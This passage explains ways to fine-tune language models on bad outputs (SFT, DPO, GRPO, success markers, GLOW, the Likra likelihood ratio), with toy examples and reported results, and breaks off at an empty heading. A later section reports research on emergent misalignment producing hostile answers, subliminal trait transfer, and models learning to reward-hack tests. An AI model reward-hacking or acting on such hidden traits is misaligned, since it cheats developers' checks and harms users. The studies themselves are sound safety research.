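# Contrastive and group-relative fine-tuning compared with supervised fine-tuning on negative examples in language models

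## Ways to train a language model on bad outputs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict how a text continues. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, reason correctly or avoid certain content. The most common form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good outputs and train the model to give them higher probability. Collecting good outputs also produces bad ones, such as wrong solutions, replies that a rater rejected and unsafe answers. An output labeled as bad for its prompt is called a negative example. Many pipelines discard negative examples, but Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that this wastes supervision, because wrong solutions often contain valid intermediate steps.

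Contrastive fine-tuning trains a model on the difference between a good output and a bad one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Group-relative fine-tuning, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Whether either approach beats SFT on the same bad outputs depends a good deal on what the good and bad outputs have in common. Shared features of right and wrong solutions to a sum usually include the language, the topic and much of the layout. A distinguishing feature is more common in good outputs than in bad ones, or the reverse, whether or not it is what makes them good.

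### Probability and gradient steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by their sum. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

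log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here π stands for the model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, an output of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of less than one in a billion. The absolute probability is therefore not very informative, and most methods use comparisons between probabilities or changes in them.

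Training adjusts the model's parameters. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that increases the log-probability of y fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short distance in that direction, and the learning rate sets how far.

At the level of logits the effect has an exact form. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other token's logit, it is minus that other token's probability. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes this identity among its supporting lemmas. (Some derivations differentiate the probability itself and not its logarithm, which brings in an extra factor of π. The formulas in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) have this factor.)

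Suppose a token has probability 0.2. A training step that raises its log-probability pushes its logit up by 0.8 units and pushes each other token's logit down by that token's probability, so the pushes sum to zero. A token already at 0.99 gets an upward push of only 0.01, so imitation updates become small once the model has learned the example. If the trainer flips the sign of the step, the target's logit goes down and the other logits go up in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities. Lowering the probability of one output therefore always raises the probability of at least one other.

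SFT applies the upward step to every output in a dataset by minimising the average of −log π(y | x). This loss does not depend on the quality of y, so SFT raises the probability of bad outputs as well as good ones.

### The reference model and the source of the outputs

Several of the methods measure change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, this is usually the model after SFT. The change in an output's log-probability is log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). If the reference model gives an output a log-probability of −40 and the current model gives it −38, the difference is 2, and the output has become about 7.4 times as likely. Trainers also use the reference model to limit drift, by adding a penalty that grows as the current model moves away from it.

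On-policy outputs, also called rollouts, are samples from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy outputs come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms online and offline, and observes that the two hardly differ at the start of training, when the model has changed little. GRPO samples each batch of rollouts from a recent snapshot of the model and can take several training steps on that batch before sampling again, so the data are slightly off-policy by the last of those steps.

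The source of the data also affects how strongly training pushes a given output up or down. With on-policy sampling, an output appears about as often as its probability suggests, so the expected push on its logit is its probability times its advantage, which measures how much better or worse the output did than average. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression* proves this for softmax policies. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries therefore gets a thousandth of the weight. With off-policy data, the developer chooses the outputs, and one that the model would never have written can get as many training steps as any other.

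### Five meanings of "training on negative examples"

"Training on bad outputs" can mean several things. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) sorts earlier work on negative samples into prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning group, some researchers have a stronger model rewrite the wrong solution into a right one before training. Others keep the wrong solution but add a prefix so that the model can tell it from the right ones. Apart from prompting, rewriting and prefixes, there are five ways to use the raw bad output. Below, y⁻ is a bad output, y⁺ is a good one, and the notation omits the prompt.

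- Imitating it, which is ordinary SFT with a bad output as the target: maximise log π(y⁻).
- Imitating it in a second model, and subtracting that model's log-probability from the first model's when scoring an answer: score(y) = log π₁(y) − log π₂(y).
- Lowering its probability, with no good output to compare: minimise log π(y⁻).
- Contrasting it with a good output, as DPO does by passing the difference in their log-probability changes since the reference model through a logistic loss: raise [log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺)] − [log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻)].
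- Scoring it within a group of rollouts, where each rollout's reward r gives it an advantage that multiplies its gradient: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Tian and colleagues use plain imitation, running SFT on wrong reasoning traces with no marker to distinguish them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) designed the subtraction method in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* to vary the number of good and bad examples independently, which a single DPO model does not allow.

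*DeepSeekMath* provides a way to compare these methods. It writes the gradient of every method it considers as ∇log π, the gradient of the log-probability, times a coefficient, averaged over some source of data. For SFT the coefficient is 1, so imitating a bad output gives it +1, and lowering its probability gives it −1. A contrastive objective gives the good output a positive coefficient and the bad one a negative coefficient of the same size. In GRPO the coefficient is in essence the advantage, so it is positive for rollouts above the group's average and negative for those below. The subtraction method does not fit this form as well, because both of its models train with +1 and the subtraction happens only when they score an answer.

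A negative coefficient produces an update that lowers the likelihood of particular responses, which *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls a negative gradient. A method can have a negative gradient with or without on-policy sampling. DPO has a negative gradient but in its usual form does no on-policy sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm on which GRPO is based, has both. SFT on preferred responses has neither. Sampling fresh outputs, keeping the best and imitating those is on-policy but has no negative gradient. Reinforcement learning belongs on this list, even though its stated aim is only to maximise reward, because once the trainer subtracts the average from the rewards, every below-average rollout gets a negative coefficient.

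The code for lowering an output's probability may differ from SFT by a single sign, but the training behaves differently. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how individual updates change a network's predictions, notes that many such methods reverse the sign of the learning rate, which loses the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, identify two causes of trouble. The objective has no lower bound, since a log-probability can always fall further, and it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead of the bad output.

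Tian and colleagues report that SFT on wrong reasoning traces, which makes those traces more likely, often transfers to other kinds of task better than SFT on correct ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement* reports good results from making wrong answers less likely. Both methods use negative examples, but they move the same probabilities in opposite directions, so their results support different interventions. The findings needn't conflict, however, because a wrong solution contains some things worth learning and some worth unlearning.

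### Four answers to one sum

Suppose a model has exactly four possible answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", each with probability 25%. Answer A sets out the working neatly and ends at 102, which is correct. Answer B is just as neat but ends at 112. Answers C and D are both jumbled, with C ending at 102 and D at 112.

Each answer has two features, tidy and correct, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. A is (1, 1), B is (1, 0), C is (0, 1) and D is (0, 0). The model has one weight for each feature, both starting at zero. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the weights for the features it has, minus a constant that makes the four probabilities add up to one. This is called a log-linear policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient of log π(y) for such a policy as the features of y minus the average features under the model. At the start, the average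 is (0.5, 0.5), because half the answers are tidy and half are correct.

Imitating A gives (1, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (+0.5, +0.5), so both weights rise. Imitating B gives (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (+0.5, −0.5): the model learns to be tidy and learns to be wrong. Pushing B down reverses that, giving (−0.5, +0.5). The model moves towards correct answers and away from tidy ones, although tidiness was never the fault in B. One step with a learning rate of 1 has these results:

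| Step | Change in weights (tidy, correct) | A: tidy, correct | B: tidy, wrong | C: untidy, correct | D: untidy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Imitate A | (+0.5, +0.5) | 38.7% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Imitate B | (+0.5, −0.5) | 23.5% | 38.7% | 14.3% | 23.5% |
| Push B down | (−0.5, +0.5) | 23.5% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 23.5% |

Lowering the probability of B raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 62%, but it also reduces the share of tidy answers from 50% to 38%. A, the best of the four answers, becomes slightly less likely. The largest gain goes to C, which is correct but jumbled, whereas B is wrong but tidy. After more steps of the same kind, the model writes almost nothing but correct, jumbled answers.

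A gains nothing because it shares a weight with B. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is proportional to the inner product of its gradient with the direction of the step. For A this is (0.5 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0, because its gain from the correct weight cancels its loss from the tidy weight. With a full-sized step, A loses a little probability. If each answer had its own logit and no shared weights, one step down on B would leave B at 10.9% and the other three at 29.7% each, so A would gain too. The tidy share would still fall, to 41%, because a tidy answer had lost probability.

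The loss of tidiness also depends on how common tidy answers were. The gradient compares an answer's features with the model's average, so pushing an answer down has little effect on a feature that nearly every answer has. If 95% of the model's answers were tidy and half were correct, pushing B down would give (−0.05, +0.5), a small loss in tidiness and a large gain in correctness. The damage is greatest for properties that the model shows some of the time, which are often the ones that a developer is still trying to teach.

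Every method that uses negative examples therefore needs a way to remove the error without changing the shared feature. The label on B marks the whole answer as bad but doesn't identify which of the two features was at fault, so the method needs another source for that information.

Real networks have no clean list of features. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the neural-network version of the formula, which has the same form but replaces the feature list with the gradient of the network's score with respect to every parameter. Whatever corresponds to tidiness is spread over many parameters rather than captured by any single coordinate of that gradient. It is also mixed with other properties and shifts during training.

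Language models add a complication because one label has to cover hundreds of tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) examines the effect of penalizing every token in a wrong answer equally. The penalty can steer the model away from a wrong line of reasoning at tokens where it was unsure, but where it was confident, the penalty mostly adds noise and may weaken its general command of language without correcting the mistake. A wrong solution to 17 × 6 contains many tokens the model is confident about, such as the restated question, line breaks and equals signs.

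The inner product from the example carries over, at least in part. *ResRL* (2026) studies training runs in which negative updates interfere with correct outputs. It examines the output head, the last layer of the network, which turns an internal vector into logits. In this layer, the inner product between the gradients for a token in a good output and a token in a bad one splits into two factors. One compares the errors in the logits, and the other compares the internal vectors just before the head. The more similar these vectors are, the more an update on the bad token affects the good one. *ResRL* estimates only the similarity of the vectors and uses it to decide how heavily to penalise the bad output.

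## Supervised fine-tuning that imitates bad outputs

SFT on a bad output gives every token the same coefficient of +1, whether the token belongs to a correct step, a line break or the mistake. The model therefore learns the error along with the layout, the vocabulary and the habit of checking a result. For the same reason, a model fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers learns the weaker model's faults.

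Equal coefficients don't produce equal pushes, though, because the push shrinks as a token's probability rises. Training therefore changes the model most where the target differs from what the model would have written. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured token losses on long reasoning traces, the written-out steps a model produces before its answer. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, meaning the student model already gave each of them a probability above 90%. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly words that steer an argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Similarly". Imitating a long trace therefore teaches the student much of how the trace's writer moves from one thought to the next, which can be a good or bad habit whether or not the final answer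 is correct.

### Wrong answers at the end of sound reasoning

Developers usually label a solution by its final answer, and one wrong step is enough to make that answer wrong. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the model has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right. About 40% of its solutions will have no errors. The rest will contain an average of about 1.5 wrong steps, which leaves more than 28 of the 30 correct.

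Real steps aren't independent, because a step that follows a mistake often builds on it. When Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) labelled the individual steps of wrong solutions in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, they counted a step as incorrect if it continued from an incorrect step without trying anything new, and as correct if it repaired the error or started a different approach. They found that correct and incorrect steps alternate in long traces, and that checking, reflection and self-correction occur more often in wrong solutions than in right ones, partly because wrong solutions tend to be longer.

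Tian and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution whose reasoning is mostly sound. The problem gives a graph of the total distance Sam drove between 6 and 11 a.m. and asks for his average speed. The labels on the vertical axis rise by 40 miles for every two grid units, but the model reads them as 40 miles per unit. It then counts the hours correctly, picks the right point on the graph, confirms the total by adding up the hourly distances, and divides 320 miles by 5 hours to get 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student that imitates this trace practices reading a cumulative graph and cross-checking a total, but also misreading an axis and declaring the wrong answer correct.

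### Students of right and wrong solutions

To find out which of these effects is larger, Tian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the mathematics dataset OpenMathReasoning and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They labelled a trace positive if its final answer matched the reference answer and negative otherwise, and dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens. This left about 3,600 traces of each kind for mathematics and 8,700 for MMLU. They then ran ordinary SFT on five smaller or older models for 20 passes over the data, using only positives, only negatives or a mixture.

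The table gives average accuracy, in percent, after training on mathematics. The mathematics average covers four tests. The general reasoning average covers MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Student | Mathematics: before | Positives | Negatives | General reasoning: before | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.24 | 38.60 | 37.20 | 24.06 | 41.50 | 52.39 |
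| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.95 | 53.51 | 53.48 | 44.49 | 51.44 | 66.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.25 | 68.24 | 63.75 | 53.24 | 65.85 | 75.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.73 | 72.01 | 74.08 | 55.60 | 71.31 | 81.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.09 | 19.67 | 20.49 | 23.10 | 36.72 | 51.07 |

The two kinds of training produce similar results on mathematics. The larger differences in mathematics scores are due in large part to one test with only 40 problems, where the 14B student loses 12.5 points by missing five more problems. On general reasoning, every student does better after training on negatives, by 12 points on average. On tests of planning and medical knowledge, the average advantage is 4 points.

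Some of the improvement over the starting models probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would get about 10%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer the grader could read. On plain MMLU, the same model starts at 66.49%, and both kinds of training lower its score, to 41.95% with positives and 62.14% with negatives.

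The reverse experiment gave a much smaller effect. After training on MMLU traces, students trained on negative examples led on average by 2 points on mathematics and 1.4 points on planning and medicine. The 14B and 32B students showed no advantage on mathematics.

### Whether the wrong solutions were wrong

Tian and colleagues also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign each negative trace to an error category. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematical negatives in a category called "Evaluation System". The labelling prompt, given in the paper's appendix, divides this category into "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the reference answer is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the trace's answer is right but the program that compares it with the reference fails to recognise it. For example, the program might reject 204/2 when the reference answer is 102.

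If the labels are accurate, 71% of the mathematical "negatives" were not shown to be wrong, and most of them were probably right. But the labels are uncertain. The prompt required Gemini to pick one error for every trace, with no option for "no error", so traces in which it found nothing wrong would tend to end up in this category, though those traces would also be correct. The true share of correct solutions could be somewhat lower than 71%, because a wrong reference answer doesn't guarantee that the model's answer was right, and Gemini may have missed real mistakes.

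Both groups of mathematics students seem to have learned mainly from correct reasoning, and their training sets may have differed mainly in the kinds of problems they contained. A problem with a faulty answer key or an awkwardly written answer is more likely to produce a "negative", and it may also be harder or less routine. Tian and colleagues don't report matching the two sets by problem, so a difference in problems could account for part of the gap.

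The MMLU traces support the same conclusion, though only weakly. Only 23% of those negatives fall under "Evaluation System", and nearly half contain a logical error, yet this is the set with the small effect. If the errors themselves helped, a set with more of them should have a larger effect, but the two sets also differ in subject and number of traces. A direct test would train students on the 1,061 mathematical traces with some other error label, but Tian and colleagues report no such run. Their result is good evidence that discarding every trace that fails an automatic check wastes useful data, but weak evidence that wrong reasoning helps.

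Yang and colleagues ran a comparison that does control for the problems. They took traces from a public dataset generated by DeepSeek-R1 and built two training sets of 19,000 traces each, with identical prompts. One set contained only right final answers and the other only wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on each and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
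|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |
| SFT on right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |

SFT on wrong solutions achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from SFT on right solutions on the 2024 problems and about four-fifths on the 2025 ones. Its scores were 11 and 5 points lower, respectively. Yang and colleagues summarise this gap as 5–10% and attribute it to the flawed steps. They describe the starting model as the base version of Qwen2.5-14B in the text but list the instruction-tuned version in their table, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Both training and testing used mathematics, where Tian and colleagues also found no general advantage for negative examples. Neither team tested whether wrong solutions help outside mathematics when the problems are the same.

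### Diversity, slower learning and hesitation

Tian and colleagues give three linked reasons for the advantage of negatives. The first is that failures are more diverse than right solutions, which follow a few templates, so a model that sees many kinds of failure has to rely on features that hold across all of them. The 71% share weakens this argument for mathematics, because most of the traces fall into a category that isn't a kind of bad reasoning.

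The second concerns the speed of training. The loss on positives drops abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data, while the loss on negatives falls more smoothly. Tian and colleagues interpret the abrupt drops as overfitting, in which a model learns shortcuts specific to its training examples. The scores during training partly fit this interpretation. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the MMLU score of the 7B student trained on mathematical negatives rises from 62.6% to 71.4%, while that of the student trained on positives rises only from 61.0% to 64.1% and then slips back. On MMLU-Pro, however, the gap between the two students is already 14 points after five passes. The paper tabulates the difference in loss only for the MMLU runs, where it is between 0.001 and 0.023 per pass and the benefit from negatives is small.

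The third is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In mathematical reasoning, the student trained on negative examples has an average entropy of 1.01 per token, against 0.75 for the student trained on positive examples. On other subjects the figures are 0.92 and 0.67. The student trained on negatives also writes "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and is more likely to get at least one answer right when allowed several attempts at a question. In one example, it reaches a wrong value for x, rechecks it against the problem and corrects it to 5, while the student trained on positives settles on x = 0, which the problem rules out.

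This third explanation fits Yang and colleagues' finding that wrong traces contain more checking and self-correction than right ones. This behavior is more common in bad outputs but not necessarily what made them bad, since it may come from the difficulty of the problem. Because SFT copies it along with everything else, a student could learn to double-check its work from solutions that failed for some other reason.

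Training on traces that show more hesitation isn't always better. Li and colleagues trained students on two sets of traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. All the traces reached the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 often branches into alternative ideas without following them far, while gpt-oss-120b follows a line of deduction to its end, and the students inherited these patterns. Students of gpt-oss-120b scored higher with all four base models, by an average of 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet their training loss stayed at about 0.6, while that of the other students fell to 0.2–0.3. Removing the most heavily branching traces from the DeepSeek-R1 set improved the average score by up to 3.6 points. Li and colleagues therefore agree with Tian and colleagues that a fast-falling loss can accompany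 worse generalisation, but their results are evidence against the idea that exploration is beneficial in itself. They tested only mathematics, so branching might still help elsewhere.

### Weighting examples by how slowly the model learns them

From the observation about training speed, Tian and colleagues derived a method called gain-based loss weighting, or GLOW. It trains on the whole mixture of positives and negatives and never looks at the labels. After each pass t, it measures how far the loss ℓ on example i has fallen since the previous pass, and computes a weight for the example:

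Δᵢ = ℓᵢ(t−1) − ℓᵢ(t)

wᵢ = α · (1 − σ(β · Δᵢ))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants that the developer sets. In the first pass every weight is 1. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5. If its loss has fallen by 0.1, the weight is 0.23, and if it has risen by 0.05, the weight is 0.65. The method gives more weight to examples on which recent training has made little progress. Early in training, negatives make up as much as 75–80% of the examples with the highest weight, and this share later falls towards half.

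For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, GLOW scores 55.18 on mathematics and 67.25 on general reasoning. Plain SFT on the same mixture scores 52.66 and 65.60, and SFT on negatives alone scores 53.48 and 66.19. The improvements are modest but appear for all five student models. GLOW also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After the same GRPO training on grade-school mathematics, the GLOW model scored 76.47% on MMLU and the plain SFT model scored 72.82%. GLOW's lead was 1.75 points before this training and 3.65 points after it.

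GLOW's weights are all positive, so the method is still imitation. It can reduce the influence of a faulty trace, but it never trains the model to make that trace less likely. It also upweights errors that the model learns slowly as much as insights learned at the same rate.

### Marking outputs as good or bad

A developer who knows which outputs are bad can include that information in the prompt. In 2024 Renxi Wang and colleagues did this for language models that act as agents, in a method called negative-aware training. They prefixed each training trajectory with a marker for success or failure. Training still uses the SFT loss, but the model now learns log π(y | x, marker), and at inference the prompt contains the success marker.

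The four answers to 17 × 6 show what the marker changes. The model now has two extra weights, one for tidiness and one for correctness, which count positively when the marker is "good" and negatively when it is "bad". It takes one training step, with a learning rate of 1, on A (tidy and correct) marked good and B (tidy and wrong) marked bad. Each example raises the shared weight for tidiness by 0.5. The shared weight for correctness doesn't change, because A raises it and B lowers it by the same amount. The two examples also have opposite effects on the extra weight for tidiness, which stays the same, but both raise the extra weight for correctness, by a total of 1.

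| After one step on A and B | A: tidy, correct | B: tidy, wrong | C: untidy, correct | D: untidy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, no markers | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| With markers, prompt says "good" | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| With markers, prompt says "bad" | 19.7% | 53.4% | 7.2% | 19.7% |

Plain SFT on both answers teaches tidiness, which the answers share, but leaves the share of correct answers at 50%. Adding markers raises that figure to 73% under the good marker and improves tidiness just as much. The bad answer contributes as much as a second copy of A would.

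A real model's weights aren't separated this neatly. The loss doesn't force the model to associate the error with the marker and the layout with everything else, and if the marker has little effect on its output, the result is close to plain SFT on a mixture of good and bad outputs. The method also trains the model to produce failures on request, because the weights for the bad marker stay in the model.

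### Unwanted traits that come along with the text

In the cases so far, the feature that accompanied the error was useful or at least harmless. In three lines of research from 2025, SFT also copied unwanted features, including some that no one could see in the text.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and then asked them questions unrelated to programming. Some of the models' answers were toxic or hostile, an effect that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't produce it. Neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material, even though the target was still insecure code and only the context differed. A plausible reading is that a request for flawed code explains the flaw, much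 as a marker would, while unexplained sabotage is better predicted by a generally malicious character, which SFT then makes more likely.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing results. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it on both seeds, and three others showed it on one. One prompt begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with ending the friendship after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

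The broad trait also appeared later than the narrow skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when Schreiber and Goldstein could not yet detect misalignment. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. They considered a stopping point safe if they found no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed a small change. They also describe a form of marking called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts themselves ask for the bad behaviour. It cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, but certain prompts could bring the behaviour back.

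Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out everything but numbers and separators, then used SFT to train a student on the result. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but it named them as its favourite animal more often after training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In the best case for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its default system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) went from mentioning the animal in 8.9% of answers to 50.4%. The share was only about 13% when they trained with that prompt and tested without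 it.

Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. Cloud and colleagues found that it appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites later work that traced the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. In that work, masking those positions mostly removed the transfer. Nief and colleagues found no effect when training updated all the model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, and only when those matrices were neither too small nor too large.

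Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict both limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, though with much smaller models. They produced transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with full fine-tuning, and between models that had different initial weights and training data. Transfer between different models was far weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in how often the teacher used each number. SFT copies such frequencies as readily as it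 copies layout, and a filter that inspects one output at a time cannot detect them.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied outputs whose final answers were all good. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. With a system prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and trained the model on them with the prompt removed. The model then hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. It hacked less when they left the prompt in place during training.

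The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest programs. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was incorrect in 20%. The label covered only the final program, so SFT reinforced the talk about passing tests along with the honest code. Removing the prompt also had the opposite effect of adding a marker, because it removed the context that explained this talk, and the model learned to produce it unprompted.

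The experiment was small, with 146 training examples, and Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect can't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up. Readers commenting on the post proposed training on the programs without the reasoning, to show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not tried it.

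## Training a second model on wrong answers and subtracting it

SFT on wrong answers trains a model to reproduce the errors along with the rest of each answer. A developer can use the resulting model to detect wrong answers, since an answer to which it assigns an unusually high likelihood is probably wrong. Hamdan and Yuret use this idea in their likelihood-ratio model, Likra. They use ordinary SFT to train two sets of LoRA weights, called adapters, on the same base model. The positive adapter is trained on questions with correct answers, and the negative adapter on questions with wrong answers. For a new multiple-choice question, Likra computes the log-likelihood of each option under both adapters, subtracts the negative adapter's value from the positive adapter's, and picks the option with the largest difference.

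### What cancels in the difference

Both adapters start from the same base model π₀, so each log-likelihood is the base model's value plus a change. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes made by the two adapters, the score becomes:

score(y) = [log π₀(y) + Δ₊(y)] − [log π₀(y) + Δ₋(y)] = Δ₊(y) − Δ₋(y)

Suppose both adapters learn that answers to science questions are short noun phrases. Δ₊ and Δ₋ then rise by about the same amount for every short noun phrase, so their difference stays about the same. The base model's log-likelihood also cancels, so the score depends only on what the two rounds of training changed.

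For example, given the four answers to 17 × 6, the positive adapter trains for one step on A (tidy and correct), and the negative adapter trains for one step on B (tidy and wrong).

| Answer | Positive adapter | Negative adapter | Positive ÷ negative | Base model ÷ negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy, correct | 38.7% | 23.5% | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| B: tidy, wrong | 23.5% | 38.7% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| C: untidy, correct | 23.5% | 14.3% | 1.65 | 1.75 |
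| D: untidy, wrong | 14.3% | 23.5% | 0.61 | 1.06 |

Both adapters learned to favor tidy answers, so tidiness has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities. The two correct answers tie at 1.65 and the two wrong ones at 0.61. The last column leaves out the positive adapter and divides the base model's 25% by the negative adapter's probability. Nothing offsets the negative adapter's preference for tidiness there, so tidy answers are penalized, and the best answer, A, scores no higher than D, which is jumbled and wrong.

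This flaw does little harm in a multiple-choice test whose options all have the same format and topic, because a penalty on the shared format lowers every option's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The flaw matters much more when a model writes its own text.

### Results on two multiple-choice tests

Hamdan and Yuret tested Likra on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a short passage. For ARC, they trained on up to 6,615 questions outside the test set and gave the negative adapter one randomly chosen wrong option per question. The scores are log-likelihoods per character, so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. Accuracy is in percent:

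| Model | ARC: before | SFT | Likra | HellaSwag: before | SFT | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

SFT on correct answers slightly raises ARC scores and slightly lowers two of the HellaSwag scores. Likra scores about 15 to 18 points higher than SFT on ARC and about 12 to 18 points higher on HellaSwag.

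Most of the improvement on ARC comes suddenly, between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 adds nearly 15 points with only eight more updates of eight examples each. By comparison, doubling the number of positive examples adds less than one point to the SFT model on average.

The numbers of positive and negative examples increased together in this run, so their effects can't be separated. Hamdan and Yuret therefore replaced the positive adapter with the untrained base model. The learning curve was similar, with the same jump at a few hundred examples, and final accuracy was still well above SFT's.

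They also varied the weight w on the negative adapter's log-likelihood. Accuracy rose with w and peaked when w was about 0.9 to 1.0. The weighted score equals (1 − w) log π₀(y) + Δ₊(y) − wΔ₋(y), so at the best weights it includes a tenth or less of the base model's log-likelihood. The base model's preference among the options seems to be of little use once the changes from training are available.

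### Wrong answers from other questions and other tests

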